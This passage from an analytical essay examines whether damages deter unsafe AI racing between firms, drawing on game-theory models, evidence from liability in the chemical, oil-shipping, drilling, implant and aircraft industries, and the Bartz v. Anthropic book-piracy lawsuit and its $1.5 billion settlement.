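*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two such firms would stop. If the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop as long as the other does. When each can see immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop before the danger passes a certain level. They may continue until disaster strikes if each finds out only after a delay, or if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop.

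In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the leading firm risks disaster whenever it gets ahead of that research. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and 10% if they kept pace with safety research. Leaving aside other complications, both would do better by keeping pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above 10% a year. But they might still race, because over a middle range of risk each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so either racing or restraint can persist.

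In both models, disaster ends the firms' profits, but neither firm pays damages. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they bore any of society's losses. Even damages much smaller than the prize might therefore move two firms from racing to restraint. The $2.55 trillion calculation leaves out this possibility because it holds the rival's behavior fixed.

An explicit agreement to slow down would be more direct, but customers have already brought an antitrust suit over AI leaders' public support for the idea.

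### Race models with a penalty

A model that leaves out damages can't show that they would fail to deter racing. Two other models come closer to including them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but may lose their own gains in an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) adds a financial penalty for the firm that releases a dangerous system first.

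Tan begins with a race that has no penalty. Suppose the winner's prize is $1 trillion, development costs $100 billion, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't, each of the two players loses $5 trillion. The one that releases first can expect to lose $300 billion:

*0.8 × $1 trillion − 0.2 × $5 trillion − $0.1 trillion = −$0.3 trillion*.

The developer that waits gets no prize and shares any disaster, so it can expect to lose $1 trillion. Each developer therefore prefers to go first, even though it can expect to lose money that way too. If the disaster were twice as bad, both would expect to lose another $1 trillion, and going first would still be better by $700 billion. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision because both developers suffer it equally.

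This argument assumes that waiting achieves nothing, because the rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway. If one developer's pause made the other more likely to pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the size of the disaster would matter again.

A penalty that only the first player pays does affect the choice. Tan would make a developer deposit money before releasing a system and forfeit it if the release was unsafe. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $3.5 trillion to remove the advantage of going first. As a general rule, Tan would set the deposit at twice what the disaster would cost each player, or $10 trillion here, so that the developer takes account of both players' losses.

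Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover global ruin, but thinks deposits could work for disasters that society would survive. A smaller deposit would still discourage some releases, but a developer might rationally forfeit it if winning the race brought total dominance.

The deposit could be smaller than Tan's rule suggests. Tan says a developer forfeits it by releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows, but in the equations the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer were certain to lose it for an uncertified release, $700 billion would have the same effect in the example as $3.5 trillion. The deposit would then work more like a regulator's fine than an award of damages, and it would require someone capable of certifying that the system was safe.

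In Tan's model, developers may also race harder because they think of themselves as careful. Suppose one player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. To that player, going first seems to reduce the chance of a $5 trillion loss by 10 percentage points, which adds $500 billion to the advantage of winning. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

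### What a company fears losing

These calculations depend on the size of the prize. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that coming first may not be much of an advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may also have no definite end, in which case a developer that lost a few months could make them up later. If the prize in the two-firm example were $20 billion instead of $1 trillion, the 5 points would be worth $1 billion, and strict liability for a $100 billion accident would just cover the cost of care.

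A second counterargument is that a bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its assets. Suppose one of the firms has $20 billion in assets and an even chance at the $1 trillion prize, and that investors wouldn't rescue it after an accident. The firm would have about $520 billion to lose, so cutting its accident risk by 2 points would be worth $10.4 billion instead of $400 million. That would justify a safety program that lowered its chance of winning by half a point, at a total cost of $6 billion, but not one that lowered it by 5 points, since those points alone are worth $50 billion.

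Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric studied this motive in a 2017 article on companies in financial distress, which Trout describes in detail. In their analysis, a company that mainly fears being ruined by liability may take more care than is efficient, because an accident would end its business. If it mainly fears being ruined by poor profits, it takes less care than even the standard judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

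A ruinous award could leave a company that had a strong reason to avoid accidents so short of money that it cuts its spending on safety. This argument draws on work about pollution, though. Many AI developers are betting on a major new product that could succeed or fail, and Evans and Gilpatric warn that their results become more complicated for such companies.

### When a careful firm falls behind

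A company that has to pay damages can also lose its place in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. For someone who always chose unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

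The researchers predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Since the setback was a private loss, a bit like a penalty, this is weak evidence that making an already severe penalty harsher may not produce more care.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. When an opponent made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of making one in the next round rose by more than 80%.

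The paper takes its title from the finding that falling behind made players less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being behind slightly lowered those odds. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm the results.

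If real developers behave the same way, a damages award that set back a careful firm could make it less careful, and its rivals might then copy it. But the game is weak evidence about awards, because players fell behind through their own and their opponents' choices, not a court award. They also played for small stakes, without the staff, investors and regulators that influence a real company. A better test would be to set some players back at random and see whether they then took more risks.

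Falling behind might also matter less than the game suggests. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind races to catch up even when both firms are otherwise showing restraint. But only the leader's position affects the risk of disaster in that model, so the other firm adds no danger until it catches up. That would be true of risks that only the most advanced systems create, but not of a chatbot that harms teenagers, which can be dangerous without being the most advanced.

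Pollution records give more direct evidence of what happens when companies run short of money. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American companies had more spills when their cash flow fell, and after outside events reduced their financial resources. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 companies that went bankrupt. They exceeded their pollution permits 50% more often as they approached bankruptcy, then returned to their earlier rate after filing. If AI developers behave similarly, the most dangerous period may be while a company is struggling to pay an award, before it recovers or files for bankruptcy.

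## What liability did to competition in other dangerous industries

Companies that run short of money pollute more, but critics of heavy liability go further and claim that it moves dangerous work from companies that can pay for accidents to companies that can't. Economists have tested this claim in industries where the law changed sharply, by comparing who did the work before and after. Some also checked whether accidents became more or less common, which matters more to the public than who causes them.

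### Small firms in hazardous trades

The best-known evidence for the claim concerns illnesses that appear years after a worker handled something dangerous. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that this delay gives companies many ways to avoid paying. For example, a large manufacturer can hand its most hazardous tasks to a small firm, which pays out its profits every year and closes before anyone falls ill.

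Liability for such illnesses grew in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries between 1967 and 1980 and found that more small firms entered industries where potential liability had risen, such as chemicals. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

That is a large effect, but a count of small firms doesn't show why they entered. Heavier liability can change prices and costs in ways that attract new firms even when every firm can pay its debts. The federal government also introduced new rules on workplace safety and pollution in the 1970s, which may have burdened small firms less than large ones. The estimate also doesn't show whether more workers fell ill.

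In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), Alberini and Austin compared accidental releases of toxic chemicals across states and over time. Many states had passed their own versions of Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, but only some of these laws made polluters strictly liable. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe.

Small firms, which were partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown. Alberini and Austin had earlier found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine in states with strict liability. Some risk may therefore have moved to firms that couldn't pay while total harm fell.

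The drop in releases appears only after a statistical correction, which is the main reason to doubt it. States with many spills may be more likely to adopt strict liability, which would make the rule look useless or harmful in a simple comparison. Alberini and Austin corrected for this, but their result depends on how well they modeled states' reasons for adopting the rule.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

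A large company can also put dangerous work in a subsidiary and let it go bankrupt after an accident. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made this easier in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about who pays to clean up a toxic site when the subsidiary that polluted it is insolvent. Some federal appeals courts had made the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while others had made it pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. The Supreme Court largely agreed with the second group, but held that a parent must also pay if it ran the polluting plant itself.

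The ruling reduced parents' liability in the regions with the broader rule and changed little elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference to study plants belonging to nearly 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two sets of regions.

Toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% in the regions where the ruling protected parent companies from liability. Plants there became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling shouldn't have affected, showed no increase.

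About 85% of the records in the study show no ground pollution, so the percentages are sensitive to how Akey and Appel treated zeros. But they found a similar increase among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling. The comparison also uses only 11 court regions, though the result held when they left out any one of them.

Both sides can cite this study. The plants polluted less when their parent companies expected to pay, as supporters of liability would predict, and more once a subsidiary's bankruptcy could protect the parent. But the study doesn't show careless companies taking business from careful ones, because production didn't shift.

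### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' federal liability and let states add their own. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on what a company could owe. Tanker owners warned that responsible companies would leave American waters to old ships whose owners had nothing to lose. President George H. W. Bush expressed the same worry when he signed the act. Critics of AI liability similarly predict that cautious developers will leave the field to careless ones.

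Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite on routes between American ports. The table gives the figures for the majors, about 20 of the largest oil companies.

| Year | Crude the majors carried (million tons) | Their share of domestic crude shipped by water | Their share of the US tanker fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55.5 | 28% | 31% |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 29% | 31% |
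| 1990 | 109.5 | 62% | 30% |
| 1991 | 110.3 | 64% | 31% |
| 1993 | 99.4 | 67% | 34% |
| 1996 | 85.5 | 67% | 42% |

Brooks compared the United States with Britain, where the law changed little. The major oil companies' domestic tanker shipments in Britain rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. In the United States they rose by 114% and stayed far above their earlier level.

However, the majors' share of the oil must have started rising before the act became law on August 18, 1990. If they had carried 29% of the oil until then, they would have had to carry more than 100% of it for the rest of the year to reach 62%. Perhaps they expected the law or were reacting to the spill itself. They also carried twice as much oil with the same share of the tankers. They could have hired ships and run them themselves, but the figures would look the same if companies had only changed whom they listed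 as the operator. The slower rise in the majors' share of the fleet, from 31% to 42%, is safer evidence that work moved to companies that could pay.

Spills from tankers and oil barges also fell, from an average of 3.7 million gallons a year in 1982–1988 to 0.8 million in 1991–1996, based on Brooks's figures. The act also required stronger hulls, so liability may explain only part of the drop.

### When a large company hires a poor one

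Brooks's explanation is that the majors feared having to pay for their contractors' accidents. Suppose a shipment earns $100,000 if it arrives and an accident does $1 million of damage. Careful shipping costs $10,000 and carries a 1% risk of an accident. Careless shipping costs $2,000 and carries a 2% risk. An oil company that can pay for the damage does best by shipping carefully, with an expected profit of $79,000.

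A contractor with $500,000 would ship carelessly, because it can lose only half of the damages. Together, the oil company and the contractor would expect to make $86,000, minus $100 for each percentage point of risk that a court makes the oil company pay the other half. Hiring the contractor stops being worthwhile when that risk passes 70%, or 57% if the damages double to $2 million.

In the example, heavier damages make the poor contractor less attractive only if the large company would have to pay more than half the time. If its chance of paying is 10%, hiring the contractor gains the company $6,000 when damages are $1 million and $14,000 when they are $2 million. The example doesn't support Brooks's broader conclusion that heavier damages discourage hiring poor contractors whenever the large company has any chance of paying.

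A large company can lower that chance by staying out of its contractors' training and supervision. In a 1972 case in Washington State, Standard Oil had given a contractor its safety manuals, and the court treated this as evidence that Standard Oil controlled the contractor's training and might be liable. Brooks also cites research by James Rebitzer, who found that large petrochemical companies often left the training and supervision of some workers to contractors, even where they could have done it better themselves.

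Some states closed this loophole by making the owner of the oil liable as well as the owner of the ship. In *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, Wood compared tanker visits to American ports and found that the majors' own tankers were more likely than others to call in those states. This finding fits Brooks's explanation and doesn't depend on what happened in 1990.

### The rest of the world's ships

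Federal law reserves voyages between American ports for American ships, so foreign operators couldn't undercut the majors on the routes in the table. Elsewhere the majors retreated, and their share of the world's tankers fell from 13% in 1989 to 9% in 1997.

*Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey 2020) describes a world shipping industry much like the one critics of liability would expect. About 90% of registered shipowners are subsidiaries with a single ship. Owners can also register a ship in a country such as Liberia or Panama, which charges a fee but may not enforce international standards. Such countries' share of the world's container ship tonnage rose from 20% in 1980 to 82% in 2019.

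Lower taxes and wages also attract owners to these registries, and no single change in the law explains the trend. Vuillemey therefore looked for signs specific to liability avoidance. Older and riskier ships were more likely to belong to one-ship subsidiaries. Owners were also more likely to move a ship into a new subsidiary in the three months after a port authority detained it for safety problems.

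Yet these ships didn't take over America's oil imports. A 1992 report for the US Department of Energy found that 25 of the best-known independent tanker companies had barely changed their trade with the United States. Brooks attributes this partly to the size of the American market, which would have been very expensive to leave. To deliver its oil, a ship also has to enter an American port, where officials can check whether its owner has the required cover.

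### What happened when Texas required cover

Texas tried to correct the problem directly in 2001 by requiring oil and gas companies to buy cover for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. A driller that goes bankrupt can leave behind wells that leak methane and contaminate groundwater. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to see how the rule affected small and large companies. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, so Boomhower could compare companies that came under the rule a few months apart.

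The effect was mainly on small drillers. Their violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while those of large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Boomhower also found a drop in high-cost production that may have done more harm than good.

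This is the best evidence that companies unable to pay had been competing unfairly. If the small drillers had already been paying for their damage, the rule should have made little difference to them. However, a small company may also struggle to get affordable cover because it is new or is short of cash, so the rule probably removed some careful drillers too.

The cover was also small compared with the damage. A Texas company with 100 or more wells could satisfy the requirement with $250,000, or at most $2,500 per well, while sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that in 11 of 13 states the required cover was less than the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that taxpayers were still becoming responsible for more abandoned wells, and that the legislature had voted to make companies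 seal wells that had been inactive for 15 years.

Companies can also sell their old wells to someone with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Low-earning wells were sold most often, and the buyers were usually smaller than the sellers. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than wells that hadn't changed hands, according to a summary in the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that one small company sold to another were about 13 points less likely to have been sealed than wells that a large company kept.

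Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, because small companies can run an old well more cheaply and so keep it going for longer. Wells sold to small companies were more likely to remain in production. That could explain why a company delays sealing a well that still earns money, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving a well unsealed after it has stopped producing.

A rule like the Texas one also depends on insurers being willing to sell coverage. At least a dozen American insurers offered pollution policies in 1983, but the market collapsed within about a year, according to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*. About eight insurers remained worldwide, and most covered small sites such as gas stations and dry cleaners. Only two would insure sites like chemical plants, where the worst accidents happen.

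### Research and supplies

Heavy liability can also change what companies develop and sell. In "Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation" (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when the costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. For the average company, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

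A company that fears lawsuits may pay for research into safer designs, but if the liability grows large enough, it does better to drop the product. This explanation fits the pattern, though Viscusi and Moore couldn't assign liability costs at random. Companies that sell novel products, for example, may both spend more on research and attract more claims. Their measure also covered product research in general, so the extra 15% wasn't necessarily safety research.

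Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a more extreme case in "When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?" (2022). Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of them failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the few cents' worth of Teflon in each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. Silicone breast implants led to a separate wave of lawsuits at about the same time. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

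Galasso and Luo found that patents on implants fell by about a third relative to patents on other medical devices. Patents on implant materials didn't fall. The suppliers' withdrawal might not explain the whole drop, because the breast implant scandal may have discouraged implant makers directly. In 1998, Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from lawsuits over implants.

The Vitek case supports the critics' point that victims sue whoever can pay. But the suppliers responded by cutting off the companies that made implants, including those that had done nothing wrong, rather than by letting poorer companies take over the dangerous work.

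Small-aircraft manufacturing is the usual example of an industry that liability nearly destroyed. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. High fuel prices and a glut of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna started building piston-engine planes again.

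"Product Liability and Moral Hazard" (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, examines what happened when planes passed the 18-year cutoff and their makers became immune from liability. Accidents became less likely, and pilots and owners took more precautions. Helland and Tabarrok attribute this to people being less careful when they or their families can expect compensation from a manufacturer.

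This shows that cutting liability can reduce accidents when the likely victims control the risk. It is weaker evidence about manufacturers, who can do little to improve a plane they sold 18 years ago. The law left them liable for new planes, where their design choices matter most. Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's users from accidents that hurt other people. Customers can avoid a seller whose products hurt them, so liability and insurance add more when the victims are strangers.

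### What carries over to AI

The growth of small firms in the 1970s is a poor guide to who will train the most advanced AI models. A small contractor could handle dangerous chemicals with little money but could not train a leading model. Oil shipping is a closer match to AI development, because a few large companies with valuable brands already dominated the business. Their experience suggests that heavy liability does not always drive such companies out of a large and profitable market.

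The evidence on small firms is more relevant to companies that adapt existing models, because adapting a model takes very little money. If a start-up's agent causes damage, the owners can close the company and start another. They can do this at least as freely as the owners of a small drilling company, which needs a state license and has wells that inspectors can find.

AI developers can use subsidiaries just as chemical companies can, so Akey and Appel's result should carry over too. The effect might be larger in AI, because American chemical plants still had to follow federal waste rules after the *Bestfoods* ruling, whereas AI developers have few binding safety rules to limit how far they cut back on care.

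Brooks's example also applies to a developer that sells access to its model through other companies. If courts usually made the developer pay for harm caused by a bankrupt customer, heavier damages would give it a reason to inspect its customers or offer the service itself. If courts rarely did so, heavier damages would make it more attractive to leave risky uses to small companies. The developer could also refuse to supply its model for risky uses at all, as DuPont did with implants. That was easy for DuPont because implants brought it almost no revenue. An AI developer can't stop selling models, but it could turn away makers of medical or companionship apps, including careful ones.

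None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the developer can avoid liability for what users do only by not releasing the model.

The Texas rule is a promising precedent for ordinary harm by small AI companies, such as an agent losing a customer's money. These accidents would be common enough for an insurer to learn which companies cause them. The rule is a weaker precedent for catastrophes, because insurers could judge each driller by its past violations but have no such record for disasters that have never happened. The pollution insurers of 1984 also abandoned the largest risks first. A government would also need the power to stop uninsured companies from operating, as Texas has with its drilling licenses.

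Almost all of this evidence concerns liability that the largest companies could survive. Exxon spent about $2 billion on restoring the Alaskan coast and over $300 million on private settlements. A jury awarded another $5 billion in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to about $500 million. Exxon remained one of the world's richest companies. That the largest oil companies kept shipping oil therefore doesn't show what they would have done if one spill could have bankrupted them. Viscusi and Moore's finding that very high liability costs reduce innovation is a reason to expect a different response, but they measured the cost of routine claims, not the threat of a single ruinous one.

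These industries also had no equivalent of the race to build the most advanced AI. An oil company that delayed a voyage to inspect a tanker lost some revenue, but it didn't risk losing the whole market to a rival that sailed on time. The fall in spills after 1990 is therefore weak evidence that the same threat of damages would persuade an AI developer to delay a release.

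## The authors' lawsuit that could have bankrupted Anthropic

Exxon could easily afford the cost of its spill, but in 2025 Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, faced a claim that could have exceeded the value of everything it owned. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had sued it in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. *Bartz v. Anthropic* is probably the closest a leading AI developer has come to a ruinous damages award.

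### How Anthropic got its books

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic acquired pirated books. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded two million more from another, PiLiMi. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

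Anthropic later grew warier of training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. Turvey emailed major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on print books, often secondhand, which contractors cut up and scanned. Anthropic also kept the pirated files.

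This is rare direct evidence that the fear of lawsuits can make an AI developer more careful. Authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, but nobody had yet sued Anthropic over books. The change also hurt Anthropic competitively. Alsup noted in the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that Anthropic's models took a "performance hit" when it stopped training them on pirated books. However, Anthropic could recover that performance by buying books, which is much easier than making up for a long delay.

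### What the judge allowed

The American doctrine of fair use permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. On June 23, 2025, Alsup ruled that training Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on books was fair use. He called the training "exceedingly transformative", and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed.

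Alsup treated the pirated library differently because Anthropic's staff planned to keep the files forever, including books they would never use for training, and because each file replaced a copy the company could have bought. He ordered a trial on the piracy and the damages. He added that buying a book later would not excuse the earlier theft, though it might reduce the damages.

Anthropic had asked for an early ruling on fair use, before Alsup decided whether other authors could join the case. That probably helped its case move faster than older ones against richer companies. Anthropic won on the question that mattered most to the industry, but the same ruling left it with almost no defense for the downloads.

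### From three authors to half a million books

On July 17 Alsup certified a class of everyone who owned the right to copy a book that Anthropic had taken from LibGen or PiLiMi. To be included, a book needed a standard catalog number and a timely US copyright registration. Anthropic argued that identifying millions of books and their owners would be unmanageable. Alsup answered that the company had downloaded catalogs along with the books and had used the catalogs to find duplicates and decide what to buy. He refused to certify a class for Books3 or for the scanned books.

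Anthropic also objected to "the prospect of ruinous statutory damages". Alsup replied that precedent barred him from considering the size of the possible award. He reasoned that if he could refuse a class action because the damages were too large, a company would become safer from lawsuits the more it copied.

### What a jury could have awarded

The law let a jury award $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 for willful infringement, and in July nobody knew how many works would qualify. Obsolete used two million works for a low estimate, and Anthropic's lawyers used five million when they warned that the case could ruin the company. The final list had 482,460 works, because many of the files were duplicates, foreign editions or books without a timely registration.

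| Eligible works | $750 each | $30,000 each | $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,460 (final list) | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.4 billion |
| 2 million | $1.5 billion | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| 5 million | $3.75 billion | $150 billion | $750 billion |

News reports often mentioned $1 trillion, which assumes about seven million eligible works, more than 14 times the final number.

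Even the true figures were dangerous for Anthropic. By July 2025 it had raised $17.2 billion, according to Obsolete, but much of that was credit for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which it could not use to pay authors. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March. Nolan (2025) reported in *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in ‘business-ending’ damages* that its revenue was running at about $4 billion a year. It was also losing money. Anthropic could have paid the minimum damages for the works on the final list. An award of $30,000 per work might have taken all its cash, and the maximum award would have exceeded its March valuation.

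A jury might well have found the infringement willful, since Mann knew the books were pirated. In 2019 another jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay music companies $1 billion over about 10,000 works, or roughly $100,000 each. At that rate, Anthropic would have owed $48 billion.

### The pressure to settle

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to review the class certification before trial. It argued that the decision put "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Law360 reported that Anthropic also warned in its petition of damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic had a strong incentive to emphasize the threat because it was trying to undo the class.

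The same is true of TechNet (2025) and the four other trade groups that filed a brief in support. Miller and Swift (2025) report in *Anthropic copyright class action 'death knell' for US AI industry* that tech groups and writers' groups warned the case could be a "death knell" for the AI industry. That is hard to believe, because Alsup had just ruled that companies could train on books they bought. The Authors Alliance (2025), joined by library groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also asked for a review and pointed to the pressure to settle. These groups had less money at stake, though they too had views on copyright to defend.

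On August 11, Alsup refused to pause the case. He wrote that if Anthropic lost big, it would be because it had done something equally big, according to IPWatchdog's *Alsup Slams Anthropic’s Request to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025). The trial was due to start on December 1.

An appeal after the trial might have come too late to prevent bankruptcy. Ed Lee, a law professor who writes the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, pointed out that Anthropic would normally have to post an appeal bond for the whole award. Obsolete reported that such a bond usually needs full collateral and costs 1% to 2% a year. For a $48 billion award, the annual fee would have been $480 million to $960 million. A judge can waive the bond, but Lee doubted that Anthropic would meet most of the usual conditions for a waiver.

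The trial judge would probably have reduced an award that large. The best-known precedent concerns Jammie Thomas-Rasset, whom record companies sued for sharing 24 songs online. One jury awarded $80,000 per song, and the judge cut that to $2,250. After another trial and another cut, an appeals court raised the sum to $9,250 per song. For the authors' final list, $2,250 per work would come to $1.1 billion and $9,250 to $4.5 billion. (An appeals court also threw out the $1 billion award against Cox, because it found that the jury had held the company liable on too broad a theory.)

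Suppose the jury would have chosen either the minimum or the Cox rate, and no judge would have reduced the award. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would then have cost less on average than going to trial if the chance of the higher award was above 2.4%. If the courts would have cut the higher award to $4.5 billion, that chance would have to be above 28%, which isn't an unreasonable estimate given the evidence of deliberate piracy. Because Anthropic's case was weak, settling may have made financial sense even without the fear of bankruptcy.

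The authors had reasons to settle too. The Ninth Circuit could have broken up the class, and a win big enough to bankrupt Anthropic might have left them waiting years to collect only part of the money.

### The settlement

The two sides announced a deal on August 26, 2025. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models. *The Cost of Training Generative AI* (Saunders, 2025) reports that Alsup at first withheld approval because he worried about the claims process and the influence of two trade associations. He gave preliminary approval that September and has since retired.

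Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she noted that owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Some objected that roughly $3,000 per work was too little when the law allowed $150,000. She answered that the payment was four times the ordinary minimum, and that courts might find a multibillion-dollar verdict unconstitutional. She also cut the fees for the authors' lawyers from the $300 million they first requested to about $102 million.

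Anthropic is paying in four installments, starting with $300 million in October 2025 and ending in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. The authors' lawyers did not expect to send out any money before the end of 2026, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026). A late appeal by a class member might delay the payments to authors further, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

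The $1.5 billion settlement was far more than the books would have cost. Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that books average about $20 and that Anthropic should have just bought them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). At that price, seven million copies would have cost $140 million.

Yet damages of $20 per work would have made piracy profitable, because only the owners of the 482,460 listed works could claim, and Anthropic would have owed them less than $10 million. To make piracy as expensive as buying, damages would have to be about $290 per listed work, or somewhat less if Anthropic had avoided buying duplicates. The actual figure of about $3,100 is 11 times that. This is roughly the right amount to deter a company that expects to get away with piracy ten times out of 11, but too much if authors nearly always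 find out and sue.

### Whether the case hit the wrong company

This case gives critics of ruinous liability a good argument. Anthropic's lawyers said it was the smallest of the companies that had used the same books. By the time the authors sued, it was buying print copies, and Obsolete said no rival had publicly matched this. Yet two days after Alsup's ruling on fair use, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar suit by 13 authors. Chhabria judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, while Alsup treated them as a separate wrong. Anthropic's exposure therefore depended partly on which judge it got.

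But the authors sued Anthropic over its own conduct. One of its founders downloaded the books knowing they were pirated, and the company kept them after recognizing the legal risk. Careful testing for bioweapons risk would not excuse that. On copyright, Anthropic behaved like the careless firm in the two-firm example, skipping a precaution it could afford. Anthropic was smaller than its rivals, which affects how much it could pay but not whether it did wrong.

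The bulk downloads also made the case unusually easy to try as a class action. The evidence came from the pirate libraries' catalogs and from internal messages, not from safety tests or published risk reports. So the case doesn't support the critics' claim that openness about safety attracts lawsuits, though it suggests that good records make a company easier to sue.

Lee noted another difference from Meta, whose lawyers had advised it on whether it could use pirate libraries. A company that honestly relies on such advice has a better defense against a finding of willfulness. This rewards companies for seeking legal advice, but also for finding a lawyer who will approve what they already want to do.

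Even if Anthropic deserved to pay, rivals that did the same thing and pay nothing gain an advantage. In 2025 Lee considered Meta and Google the least exposed. OpenAI and Microsoft faced suits in New York by authors and news publishers, and Lee thought OpenAI could owe far more than Anthropic if the judge there followed Alsup. Those suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, so other developers may yet have to pay, as Anthropic did first.

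### Anthropic after the settlement

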